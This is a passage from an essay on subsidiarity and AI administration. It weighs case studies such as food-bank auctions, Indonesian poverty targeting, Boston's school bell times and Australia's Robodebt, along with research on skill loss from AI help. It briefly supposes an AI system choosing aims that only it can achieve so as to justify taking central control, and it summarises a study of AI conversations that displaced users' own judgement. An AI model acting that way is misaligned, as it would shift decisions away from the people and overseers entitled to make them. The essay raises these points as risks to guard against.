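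The design falls short of subsidiarity in two ways. Its warnings only travelled upward, so a town that adopted the procedure should add a stage at which the higher body offers help before it takes over, and a rule that returns the matter to the lower body once the problem is solved. The procedure also suits only problems that show up as an abnormal number, such as a stopped machine, and not disagreements about what the factory should make, which a manager cannot fix by a deadline.

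### The river town's four problems

The river town can handle the flood barrier alone if the aim is to keep its high street dry, but not if the aim is to limit flood damage across the valley, because it has no reason to count the damage downstream. A body for the whole valley can do better on the second aim because the barrier affects places outside the town, so the comparison test is met too. But the valley body may act only as far as these reasons apply, so it may limit the extra water the barrier sends downstream and must leave the rest to the town. The duty to help would also require the system to share its flood model with the lower town, which may have no engineers to check the river town's claims.

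The council can keep control of the bus timetable, while the system drafts alternatives and explains who gains and loses from each. Buses that meet a regional train are an exception, because somebody has to coordinate the times across several towns. That would justify deciding the connections regionally, but not the route past the church. If the buses keep running late, a procedure like Beer's could give the council until the next timetable revision to fix the delays before anyone else intervenes.

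In the quarrel over the drums, the two neighbours are the lowest level, and even the town council is a higher body. The neighbours should have some time to settle it themselves. If they fail, the system could offer help that leaves the decision with them, such as finding a soundproofed room for the drummer. A binding order about hours should be the last resort. But if the drummer has made threats and the night worker is afraid, waiting leaves the night worker in danger, so the town should act on the threats at once. Once the night worker is safe, the two may again be able to agree on practice hours, perhaps with a mediator present.

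The choice of a care home belongs to the daughter and her father. Subsidiarity also applies within the family, so his wishes count even when they conflict with hers. Help could include an explanation of the fees, a trial week in the home and a few hours of paid care, so that she does not have to decide while exhausted. A gas explosion could kill the people next door, which might justify requiring an automatic gas shut-off valve. It would not justify deciding where the father lives if a valve is enough to protect the neighbours. The order of the public waiting list does need a common rule.

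### Vagueness, local tyranny and unequal means

These answers depended on judgements about what was sufficient and what the aim was, and some philosophers think that such judgements alone determine the answers. Da Silva (2023), in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, concludes that subsidiarity itself is not useful for dividing powers, because it gives no guidance on many subjects. Da Silva (2025), in *Subsidiarity, states, and intermediate groups*, still sees a distinct role for it outside constitutional law. Follesdal agrees that subsidiarity leads to specific conclusions only when the ultimate objectives are given. Catholic thinkers can rely on a shared idea of the good life and on a hierarchy that settles who decides, but a society that disagrees about both cannot.

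In the case of the barrier, changing the aim reverses the answer, so this objection is largely correct. But subsidiarity can still be useful for deciding who has to justify what. Once somebody has set the aim, anyone who wants a central decision must show which part of the problem the town cannot solve. If they fail, the matter stays with the town. The objection does identify a danger for AI administration. A system that could set its own aims might choose ones that only it could achieve, such as equal waiting times at every bus stop in the country, and so pass both tests every time. People outside the system therefore have to set the aims.

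Another objection is that local power can be oppressive. James Madison argued in 1787 that a small society has fewer parties and interests, so the same majority wins more often and can more easily oppress everyone else. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli give the example of South Africa, where people long defended apartheid with a version of subsidiarity drawn from Dutch Calvinism, in which each social group was sovereign in its own circle. The black population had not chosen this separation. The government created the so-called homelands and then claimed to be letting them govern themselves.

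Follesdal responds by distinguishing between theories that protect local bodies from interference and theories that promote the interests of individuals. He finds theories of the second kind easier to justify, because they give a local body authority only if it serves the people under it. Under these theories, a higher body may protect a minority from the town council. But Follesdal accepts that they also support subsidiarity less strongly. They might give an AI administrative system a great deal to do, because almost every local decision makes somebody worse off and a good system could always identify that person. To prevent this, a society could let the system intervene only to protect a short list of basic rights, such as physical safety or an equal vote. Residents with lesser complaints, such as the loss of a bus stop, would have to take them to the council.

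Towns also differ in what they can afford. Suppose the river town and the lower town each need to spend 1 million on flood protection, and the same tax rate raises 1.5 million in the river town but only 0.4 million in the lower town. The lower town fails the sufficiency test only because it is poor. If a central system takes over flood protection in such cases, poorer towns will lose self-government that richer towns keep. A grant of 0.6 million would let the lower town do the work itself. This is another reason to apply the test only after a town has received help.

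A grant does not help when a town could act but refuses to. Canadian courts ask whether the provinces are unable to deal with a matter before allowing some kinds of federal action, and Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli ask what should happen when a province is able but unwilling. If the lower town spends the grant on a fountain, the answer depends on who is at risk from flooding. Adults who voted for the fountain and own the houses at risk have a fair claim to be left alone. But their children cannot vote, and tenants who voted against the fountain may be unable to afford to move. A higher body would be justified in making sure that the children and tenants at least had a warning system and a safe way out.

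## What happened when decisions were moved to a centre, to a computer or back?

Whether a lower body can do a job adequately is partly a question of fact. A few organisations have tested it by moving decisions between levels and measuring the results, and others have moved decisions from officials to software. Most of these cases are much smaller than a mandate to run a town, but they help to show why some decisions went badly. A more capable system would fix some of those faults but not others.

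### Food banks that bid for their food

Feeding America is a charity that distributes food from manufacturers and shops to about 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it decided centrally which food bank got what. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes the old system, which he helped to replace. Each food bank's place in a queue depended on how much food it had received relative to the number of poor people in its area. When a truckload came in, Feeding America offered it to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to reply. A food bank that refused the load lost its place in the queue, just as it would have if it had accepted.

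The queue worked as its designers intended. A food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food by weight. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks handed out, and it knew little about the rest, which came from local donors. It once offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them. Prendergast thinks treating all food banks alike was close to the best Feeding America could do with the information it had.

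In July 2005 the charity replaced the queue with auctions. It gives each food bank an artificial currency called shares, in proportion to local need. The food banks bid their shares for truckloads of food twice every weekday, and each night the charity divides the spent shares among all of them, again by need. The centre still decides how much buying power each region has, but the food banks decide how to use it. They can earn shares by taking food that nobody wants, and the smaller ones can borrow shares or bid jointly. John Arnold, a food bank director on the design committee, opposed the auctions at first. "I am a socialist," he told Prendergast. "That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the system's keenest users. The auctions were still running in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

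The bids revealed needs that nobody at the centre had guessed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had more produce than they could use. Food banks with generous local donors bought a little of what they lacked and left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Prendergast takes the food banks that bought mostly cheap food to be the ones short of everything. They got 66 per cent more of the cheap foods than under the queue, and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones.

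Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million a year because food banks collected it from closer by. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, uses bids from 2014 to 2017 to model what each food bank needed, and estimates that the gain was equivalent to 32.7 per cent more food, with about 88 per cent of food banks better off. Every food bank left the queue at once, so both estimates depend on a reconstruction of what the queue would have done, not on an experiment.

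Altmann also simulated designs between the queue and the auctions to see where the gain came from. About 36 per cent came from letting food banks signal how much they wanted a load. Another 48 per cent came from offering many loads together instead of one at a time, so a food bank could see what else was available that day before committing. A central office could also allocate food in batches, although the simulation measured the benefit of batches only within auctions.

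Full decentralisation did badly in the same simulations. Some food charities in effect leave each food bank to rely on nearby donors. When Altmann simulated this by offering each load only to the nearest food bank, the system produced 20 per cent of the benefit of the auctions. The food banks needed both a national pool of food and the freedom to choose from it.

The queue's failure looks like the problem Hayek described of getting local information to the centre, and a modern system could fix much of it. Altmann attributes 93 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in food banks' stocks, and software could report those stocks to the centre every hour. An AI with that information would not have sent potatoes to Idaho. But if the centre gave more food to emptier warehouses, food banks would have a reason to understate what they held. An auction discourages exaggeration,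 because shares that a food bank spends on cereal can't be spent on pasta.

Prendergast is cautious about copying the design elsewhere. A food bank that loses an auction can soon try again, because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day. Food banks also take part for years, so it makes sense for them to save shares. A family that needs a care-home bed this week cannot save its shares for a better bed next year.

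### A formula and a village meeting

Feeding America knew roughly how many poor people lived in each area, but governments that want to help particular households have to work out which ones are poor. This is difficult where most people work informally and have no record of their income. Indonesia's national cash programme of 2005 relied on lists from neighbourhood leaders and a survey of household assets. The World Bank estimated that 45 per cent of the money went to households that were not poor, and that 47 per cent of poor households got nothing. More than 2,000 village officials later refused to take part.

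Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, ran an experiment with the government in 640 villages. In one neighbourhood of each village, a fixed number of households received a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. A lottery assigned each neighbourhood one of three methods for choosing the households. In a third of the villages, officials recorded each household's assets and used a formula to predict its spending from them. In another third, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. The rest used a hybrid, in which residents met to rank the households and officials then used the formula to choose among those near the bottom.

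The researchers had already surveyed households' actual spending, so they could count the mistakes. A mistake was a household spending less than about $2 per person a day (adjusted for local prices) that received nothing, or one spending more that received money. The formula misclassified about 30 per cent of households and the meetings about 33 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The formula still missed 52 per cent of poor households. The meetings did at least as well among the very poorest, and most of their extra mistakes involved households near the line.

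The gap also had little effect on poverty when Alatas and colleagues simulated a monthly payment as large as the national programme's. The formula reduced the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent and the meetings reduced it to 32.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Residents preferred the meetings. Each village's comment box received an average of about 1.7 complaints under the formula and 0.6 after a meeting. Among neighbourhood heads, 57 per cent considered the formula appropriate and 94 per cent considered the meeting appropriate. Meetings also cost less, at $65 a village compared with $146 for the formula, or $110 compared with $153 if residents' time is included.

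To test the common fear that local leaders will steer money to their relatives, the researchers invited only leaders to half of the meetings. Mistakes were no more common at these meetings than at the open ones, and leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money when recipients were chosen at meetings than when they were chosen by the formula. A larger payment might have tempted leaders more. Tiredness was a bigger problem. Ranking 75 households takes at least 363 comparisons, and the error rate was 5 to 10 percentage points lower for the first household considered at a meeting than for those in the second half. An AI could help by choosing which comparisons to make, and the residents would still do the ranking.

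Much of the remaining gap came from different definitions of poverty. The formula predicted spending, while residents also considered a household's ability to earn. They ranked a widow's household as poorer than another with the same spending. The meetings' rankings matched people's ratings of their own position better than the formula's did. A better formula could find many of the poor households that this one missed, but predicting spending more accurately would not show that spending is the right measure of poverty.

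The hybrid villages are especially relevant to an AI administrative system because residents took part but the formula made the final choice. Neighbourhood heads there were happier and received fewer complaints than heads in villages that used the formula alone, but ordinary households were not detectably more satisfied. Satisfaction was about the same whether 48 per cent of households attended the meeting or 18 per cent did. People seem to have cared more that local people made the decision than that they attended the meeting themselves.

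*Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, reports a later trial in 600 Indonesian villages that moved the first step to households, which had to apply if they wanted help. This picked out poorer people than the formula did, at a lower administrative cost, while community meetings again did less well. Applying takes time, which probably puts off people who do not need the money, so households' choices give the government information it could not easily collect.

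### Purchasing officers in Punjab

In Punjab, Pakistan, officers who bought supplies for public offices needed auditors to approve each purchase before payment, and the auditors could keep asking for more documents. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran an experiment with about 600 of these officers in 26 districts and published it in 2021. A lottery gave some officers more autonomy, with more cash to spend without approval and a fixed list of the documents auditors could demand. Others could earn a bonus for buying at good prices, some got both, and the rest carried on as before.

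Autonomy alone reduced prices by about 9 per cent without reducing quality, and it saved the most where auditors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonuses did little on average, but they worked where auditors were prompt.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, concludes that elaborate checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends letting officers buy freely and auditing them rigorously afterwards. That conclusion applies better to slow human auditors than to an AI that could approve a purchase within seconds, because officers gained much less from autonomy where approval was already quick. The study covered standard goods such as paper, for which a good price is easy to recognise, so it offers less guidance about a bridge contract, where a corrupt official could hide far more.

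A central auditor that only checks purchases afterwards can still be useful. If one school pays twice as much for paper as every other school in the province, only someone with all the receipts will notice. An AI could check the river town's purchases this way and report to the council, without any power to stop a payment.

### Boston's buses and school bells

Boston's public schools kept one computed plan and dropped another within about two weeks. The one they kept came from a competition for better bus routes, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. The team's algorithm assigned pupils to stops, combined stops into routes and matched routes to vehicles. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the schools used it for two years running, and that it reduced the bus fleet by 7 per cent in 2017.

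The district then used an algorithm to help set each school's opening time. Staggered hours let one bus serve several schools, but the district also wanted teenagers to start later, young children to get home before dark, and schools with medically fragile pupils to get priority. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) quotes an official who said there were about 1.8 octodecillion possible arrangements (a number with 58 digits).

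The plan did very well on some of these aims. It would have raised the share of high schools starting after eight from 27 to 94 per cent. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, also defended it as fairer, saying that only 10 per cent of white elementary pupils then started before eight, compared with 31 per cent of black and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that the plan would have raised the share to just under half in each group. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was among the groups that warned of disproportionate harm to families of colour, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*. Equal shares of early starts could still burden some families more, since some parents can change their working hours or pay for childcare and others cannot.

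The changes for individual schools were often drastic. Seventeen schools would have opened at least two hours earlier. One elementary school's day would have ended at 1.55 instead of 4.10, leaving working parents to find hours of extra childcare. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, would have started at 7.15 instead of 8.30, although the district had promised to make exceptions for such schools. One three-year-old there was fed by tube overnight and needed almost two hours to get ready in the morning.

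The district had consulted people through a survey, which drew more than 10,000 responses. Families overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8 and 8.30, but staggering the buses meant that many schools had to open outside that half hour. The survey asked about ideal times, so it could not show which families could best cope with other times. After releasing the plan, the district offered transfers to other schools and letters to employers but, as WBUR noted, did not offer to rerun the calculation for a single school. Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December 2017. In his letter, which appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he admitted that the plan had disrupted family schedules more than he intended.

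The computer had solved the problem people gave it, but that problem put too little weight on how far each school's hours would move. Programmers could have given these changes more weight or limited each school's shift, and accepted a smaller saving on buses. They would still have needed to know how much families minded, and many parents had no reason to work this out until they saw a time listed for their own school. A faster system could publish a draft, collect objections and produce a revised plan the next day, then repeat the process several times.

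Some people also lost out when the plan was withdrawn. Most high schools kept their early starts, and the teachers' union said the decision was bad news for schools whose day ended after four. A petition against the plan had more than 4,500 signatures within days, but it counted only the people who objected, so the protest does not show that the old hours were better for the city as a whole. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, told K-12 Dive, an education news site, that it is hard to see the big picture "when your kids are affected negatively". That is true, but the parents also knew things about their mornings that the citywide view left out. The district kept using the team's work to make its buses more efficient.

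### Two ways to look for benefit errors

Australia's Robodebt scheme used far simpler arithmetic than Boston's and did far more damage. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. From 2015, the government compared these reports with annual incomes in tax records. Unless a person supplied better evidence, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated any difference from the reported earnings as a sign of overpayment.

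Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. The system averages her annual income of 13,000 dollars to 500 a fortnight and counts that amount as undeclared earnings in each fortnight she claimed. If every dollar of earnings reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the system bills her for 3,250 dollars she does not owe. She has to find old payslips to prove the debt is wrong.

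The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law.

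People could appeal, but their appeals did not correct the scheme. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed these rulings nor applied them to everyone else, so one person could win while thousands of debts calculated the same way remained. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in court. The Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language and independent scrutiny of the algorithms.

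Robodebt is weak evidence about the abilities of an AI administrative system, because any competent system would detect the error of using an average to work out what someone earned in a particular fortnight. It is stronger evidence about the institution around the system. The government's own lawyers had warned that the debts were unlawful, but officials who were counting on the savings had little reason to listen to them, or to an honest AI, which would have given the same warning.

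Amsterdam took much more care with Smart Check, a model it built to pick out welfare applications for closer inspection. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of it in June 2025. The city excluded nationality and gender from the inputs, chose a type of model that people could inspect, and tested it for bias. The model could only flag applications, and staff still decided who would receive benefits.

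Smart Check was trained on past investigations. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data. In 2023 they tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers, and the city ended the project.

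A more powerful model might not have done much better with the same records, because they covered only people whom officials had chosen to investigate and contained little about people officials tended to trust. The city could have got better data by investigating applicants at random, but that would have put many honest people under suspicion. An advisory council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project, and a more accurate model would not have satisfied everyone who objected to the project's purpose. The same kind of model could search for people who are entitled to benefits but have not claimed them.

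Amsterdam's pilot nevertheless worked as a test. The city tried the model on a limited number of cases, compared it with the existing method and stopped when it brought no improvement. Australia, by contrast, used Robodebt for four years before abandoning the method.

### What governments have delegated by late 2026

Governments have since announced much more ambitious uses of AI, which can be sorted by the four degrees of delegation: advice, fixed rules, case-by-case allocation and making rules.

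Most published evaluations concern systems that give advice. In a British trial whose results were published in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of the software later that year and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. The British government also tested a tool that sorts replies to public consultations. On a Scottish consultation with more than 2,000 responses, the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials did. Ukraine's software for checking draft decrees is also advisory.

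Governments already apply fixed rules automatically, as Abu Dhabi does when it renews licences. German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where specific legislation permits them and the decision involves no discretion or judgement.

AI is beginning to help with case-by-case allocation, with restrictions. In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, started a six-year trial in six states, in which private contractors use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. A request can be approved quickly, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. This gives patients some protection against bad automated refusals, provided the clinician reviews the case and doesn't just sign off on it. However, the contractors earn a share of the money that Medicare does not spend, so they have a reason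 to refuse too often even if their software is accurate.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to help write and revise laws, and officials expected it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. As long as people decide whether to adopt the drafts, the system's formal role is still advisory.

The Emirates' 50 per cent target for agentic AI doesn't correspond to a single degree, because it counts services, which differ greatly in how much authority they require. Automatically renewing a million parking permits, for example, would require less authority than deciding which hundred families should lose a housing benefit.

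Albania's AI minister, Diella, has the highest title of these systems, but its role is among the least certain. Before its appointment, it was a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. The prime minister, Edi Rama, said that decisions on public contracts would move to it step by step, and a decree made him responsible for setting it up and running it. When the government announced the appointment, it did not explain what human oversight there would be. It is unclear how far Diella has moved from helping people obtain documents to deciding who gets each public contract.

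None of these projects gives an AI system final authority to make general rules for a country. The strongest formal powers cover routine cases, under rules that people wrote beforehand. The evaluations mostly measure whether officials save time or whether the system's output matches theirs, rather than whether people are better off when the system decides.

### Calculation, data, goal and appeal

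Greater capability would help with some of the older systems' faults much more than with others, but none of those systems failed because its computer was too slow.

| Decision | Main source of trouble | What a far more capable system could change |
|---|---|---|
| Food-bank queue | No data on local stocks | It could track stocks, but food banks might misreport them |
| Indonesian formula | Thin data, and a disputed idea of poverty | It could predict spending better, but the dispute would remain |
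| Punjab's purchase approvals | Slow auditors | It could approve purchases at once |
| Boston's school hours | A goal that neglected disruption, and no review for one school | It could revise the plan after each objection, but families' wishes would still conflict |
| Robodebt | An invalid inference, and rulings that officials did not apply to others | It would avoid the inference, but could not make officials act on warnings |
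| Smart Check | Unrepresentative records | Little, without better records |

Central calculation worked best when people agreed on the goal and the data meant the same thing everywhere, as with Boston's bus routes, kidney exchange and stock control in large retail chains. Local choice worked best when needs kept changing in ways the centre could not see, as at the food banks, or when the centre took too long to answer, as in Punjab.

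The more successful designs usually divided the decision between the centre and local people. Feeding America sets each food bank's budget, and the food bank chooses the food. In the Indonesian experiment, a central formula fixed how many households in each neighbourhood would receive money, and a local meeting chose which ones. In both cases the centre compared places, which no single place could do fairly, and local people made the comparisons they understood best.

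These cases cannot show what a much more capable system would do. Feeding America's queue, the Indonesian formula and Robodebt could not read a letter, ask a follow-up question or detect that an answer made no sense. A modern system could have telephoned the parents at the Henderson School before proposing a 7.15 start. The cases are also unrepresentative, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to dramatic successes and failures than to software that has renewed licences for ten years without trouble. Robodebt therefore does not show that AI administration must fail, nor do Boston's buses show that it would succeed with school hours.

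Whether a decision gets reversed depends much less on how capable the software is than on whether someone with the authority to reverse it acts. Boston's parents got their old school hours back within about two weeks because the superintendent had the authority to withdraw the plan and reason to listen to them. Australians who disputed their debts were often right, and some had a tribunal ruling to prove it, but for years nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so.

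## Should an AI handle people's small personal problems?

Small personal problems, such as a quarrel, a form to fill in or a choice of job, mainly concern one person or a few people who know each other. Subsidiarity leaves these problems with the people who have them, but it also includes a duty to help. It does not specify how far that help should go, and a very capable system could remove many of these problems.

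### What small problems cost

If each of the river town's 5,000 residents spends an hour a week on forms, bookings and telephone queues, the total equals the working hours of 125 full-time workers. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan explain that people dealing with public offices have to find out what they are entitled to, do what the office requires, and put up with the stress or shame of asking.

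The daughter, for example, may be entitled to a payment for looking after her father. She has to find out that it exists, gather his bank statements and medical letters, and tell a stranger that he can no longer wash himself. A healthy person with savings could do this in an afternoon, or give up without much harm. But people are mostly entitled to this kind of help because they are ill or poor, which also makes it harder to claim. Herd and Moynihan argue that such burdens are often a political choice, since a government that dislikes a benefit can make it hard to get without abolishing it.

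Policy in Practice, a British company whose software finds people who are missing out on benefits, estimated in 2024 that about £23 billion a year went unclaimed in Britain. The estimate comes from modelling, and the company benefits from a high figure, but even half that amount would be a lot of money. An AI that already had a person's records could complete a claim in seconds.

An Indonesian trial in which households had to apply for help suggests that some hurdles are useful. But a form that requires good eyesight or a clear head will put off people who need the help.

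Family and friends solve many small problems, and subsidiarity leaves these problems to them. But some people have no family or friends, and others need help because of their family. A woman who wants to leave a husband who opens her post cannot ask him for help, and in a small town the neighbours may be his friends. An AI system that answers her privately, even at night, may be the only help she can reach.

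### Small matters and the habit of choosing

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought small matters were especially dangerous to hand over. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a mild government that provides for everyone's comfort and wants to be the only judge of it. Such a government might as well spare people "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

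Tocqueville called it "especially dangerous to enslave men in the minor details of life", because small decisions come up every day. People rarely revolt against control over such decisions, since no single case is worth a revolt. But being thwarted a little at a time leads them to give up using their own will, and Tocqueville doubted that such people could choose their rulers well.

The government Tocqueville described imposed rules that people had to obey, whereas a system that books a dentist's appointment on request doesn't stop anyone from doing what they want. His argument therefore applies most directly to help that people cannot refuse. It applies to voluntary help only if lack of practice also makes people lose the habit of choosing.

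In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave three reasons for caution about government help, even when it doesn't restrict anyone. The first was that private people often do a job better than officials. The second was that in many cases people should do the job themselves even if they do it worse, as "a means to their own mental education". The third was that every unnecessary task given to a government adds to its power, which he considered a great evil.

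A very capable AI weakens the claim that private people do the job better. It does not weaken the claim about education, because Mill made that claim while granting that officials were better at the job. It strengthens the worry about power, since a system that answers everybody's questions would have great influence even without formal authority. Earlier in the book, Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, try lawsuits and even say prayers. He thought exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss, because what people become matters as well as what they get done.

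But some tasks teach much more than others. Mill's examples were juries, local government and voluntary associations, where people have to weigh evidence or persuade one another. Filling in a benefits form for the fourth time teaches the daughter little. If the system fills it in, she has more time for decisions that exercise her judgement.

### Better conditions or a better fixer

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that a well-meaning superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should improve the background conditions of life and leave people to steer their own lives within them. He compared this to courts following precedent, which may give a worse result in a single case but lets people plan around predictable rules. If a superintelligence kept stepping in case by case, people's lives would depend more on its choices than on their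 own.

In the river town, the system could help architects design flats with thicker walls, so that fewer neighbours quarrel over noise, and leave the remaining quarrels to the neighbours. This avoids much of what Tocqueville feared, but it does not help the night worker sleep this week. Changing background conditions also involves choices, since thicker walls may mean higher rents and somebody has to decide whether quiet or lower rents matter more.

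Isaac Asimov's short story *All the Troubles of the World* (1958) is about a machine that deals with everyone's problems directly. Adults confide in a giant computer, Multivac, which uses what it knows to predict crimes. Officials discover that Multivac has arranged a plot to destroy itself, and when one of them asks what it wants, it answers that it wants to die.

The story is not evidence, but it illustrates some drawbacks that are easy to overlook. A machine has to know people's secrets to solve all their problems, and in the story officials use those secrets to confine a man to his home for a crime he has not committed. The ending also raises the possibility that helping people could harm the machine, which would matter if AI systems can suffer.

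### Learning by deciding

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, accepts that people will need AI to cope with the number of choices they face, but worries that they could end up with "autocomplete for life", in which their priorities are no longer their own. He also thinks a central decision aid could weaken what he calls decentralised adaptive learning, in which many people make their own decisions, see what happens and adjust. This extends Hayek's discovery argument to private life, because people partly discover what they value by making decisions.

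One of Koralus's examples is pensions. When employers promised a pension based on final salary, workers had little need to plan for retirement, but that stopped being true when pensions changed. Enrolling workers in a savings plan by default may solve the new problem, but it leaves them without practice at planning when the next change comes. He does not measure this effect, and some workers might never become good investors however much they practised.

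He also identifies a cost of tailoring, which made central decisions more attractive in the mosquito case. People who all see the same warning label on a drink can discuss it and object together, but if a system frames each person's choices differently, nobody knows what the others saw. Boston's parents could organise against the new school hours within days because they had all seen the same plan.

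Koralus wants AI to work more like a good philosophy tutor, who raises questions a student has overlooked and leaves the conclusion to the student. He counts a change of mind as the student's own if it would survive further relevant questions. He admits that questions can also manipulate people. For example, a food delivery app that asks whether you have seen today's most popular dish may exploit a fear of missing out that you would dismiss if you stopped to think. He therefore wants the system to seek the truth, and its user to own and control it.

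### Does help make people less able?

Experiments can test part of Mill's claim about practice. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a code library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

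The four programmers who had the AI write everything finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took an average of two and a half minutes longer and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not explain the difference. The study also lasted only about an hour, so it tested how well people learned something new, not whether they lost existing skills.

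Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect in a larger trial. They analysed results from 585 people who solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI that had been given the answers. After eleven problems, they removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10 per cent compared with 7, but that difference could be due to chance.

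People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. This seems to be only weak support for giving hints, because the groups probably differed in more than how they used the AI. The few people who had the AI and reported not using it solved 89 per cent, well above the group that never had it.

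In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published stronger evidence about hints from an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam, taken without it, than pupils who had practised without AI. A version designed to give hints largely removed this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had used no AI.

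There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The drop is worryingly large, but the study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of it.

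Everyday comparisons are even harder to interpret. In pilots for *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on exams where they could not, but the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing.

Even losing a skill may not matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By this standard, the daughter can safely forget how to fill in a form as long as the system keeps working, but the drummer would lose something more important if he forgot how to apologise.

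Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, uses a mathematical model to explain why sensible people might not stop delegating to an AI before they lose an important skill. To illustrate part of the model with invented numbers, suppose a person's skill falls by a tenth each year, but doing all the work herself adds 10 points. If she starts at 100, she stays there. If she gives four fifths of the work to an AI, practice adds only 2 points a year. Her skill drops to 92 after a year and about 67 after five, and gradually approaches 20. Meanwhile, the AI does the work well, and each year without a breakdown makes her less worried about one.

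Meng's model does not test whether people behave this way. It also assumes that a person with no skill gets nothing from AI, which is wrong for a system that can complete a form on its own. The assumption fits a quarrel better, because even if a system writes the drummer's apology, the drummer still has to mean it.

### Advice about other people

Sharma and colleagues also looked for harm in ordinary use by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that depended on their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations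 about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Some people sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, but people who regret a message may not come back to say so, and the study could not follow people from one conversation to the next. It covered one company's product, and two of its four authors worked for that company.

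About a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy reliance on AI involved people whose other support had collapsed. The study cannot show whether these people turned to AI because they had nobody else, or withdrew from others after turning to it. If they had nobody else, taking the AI away could leave them with no help.

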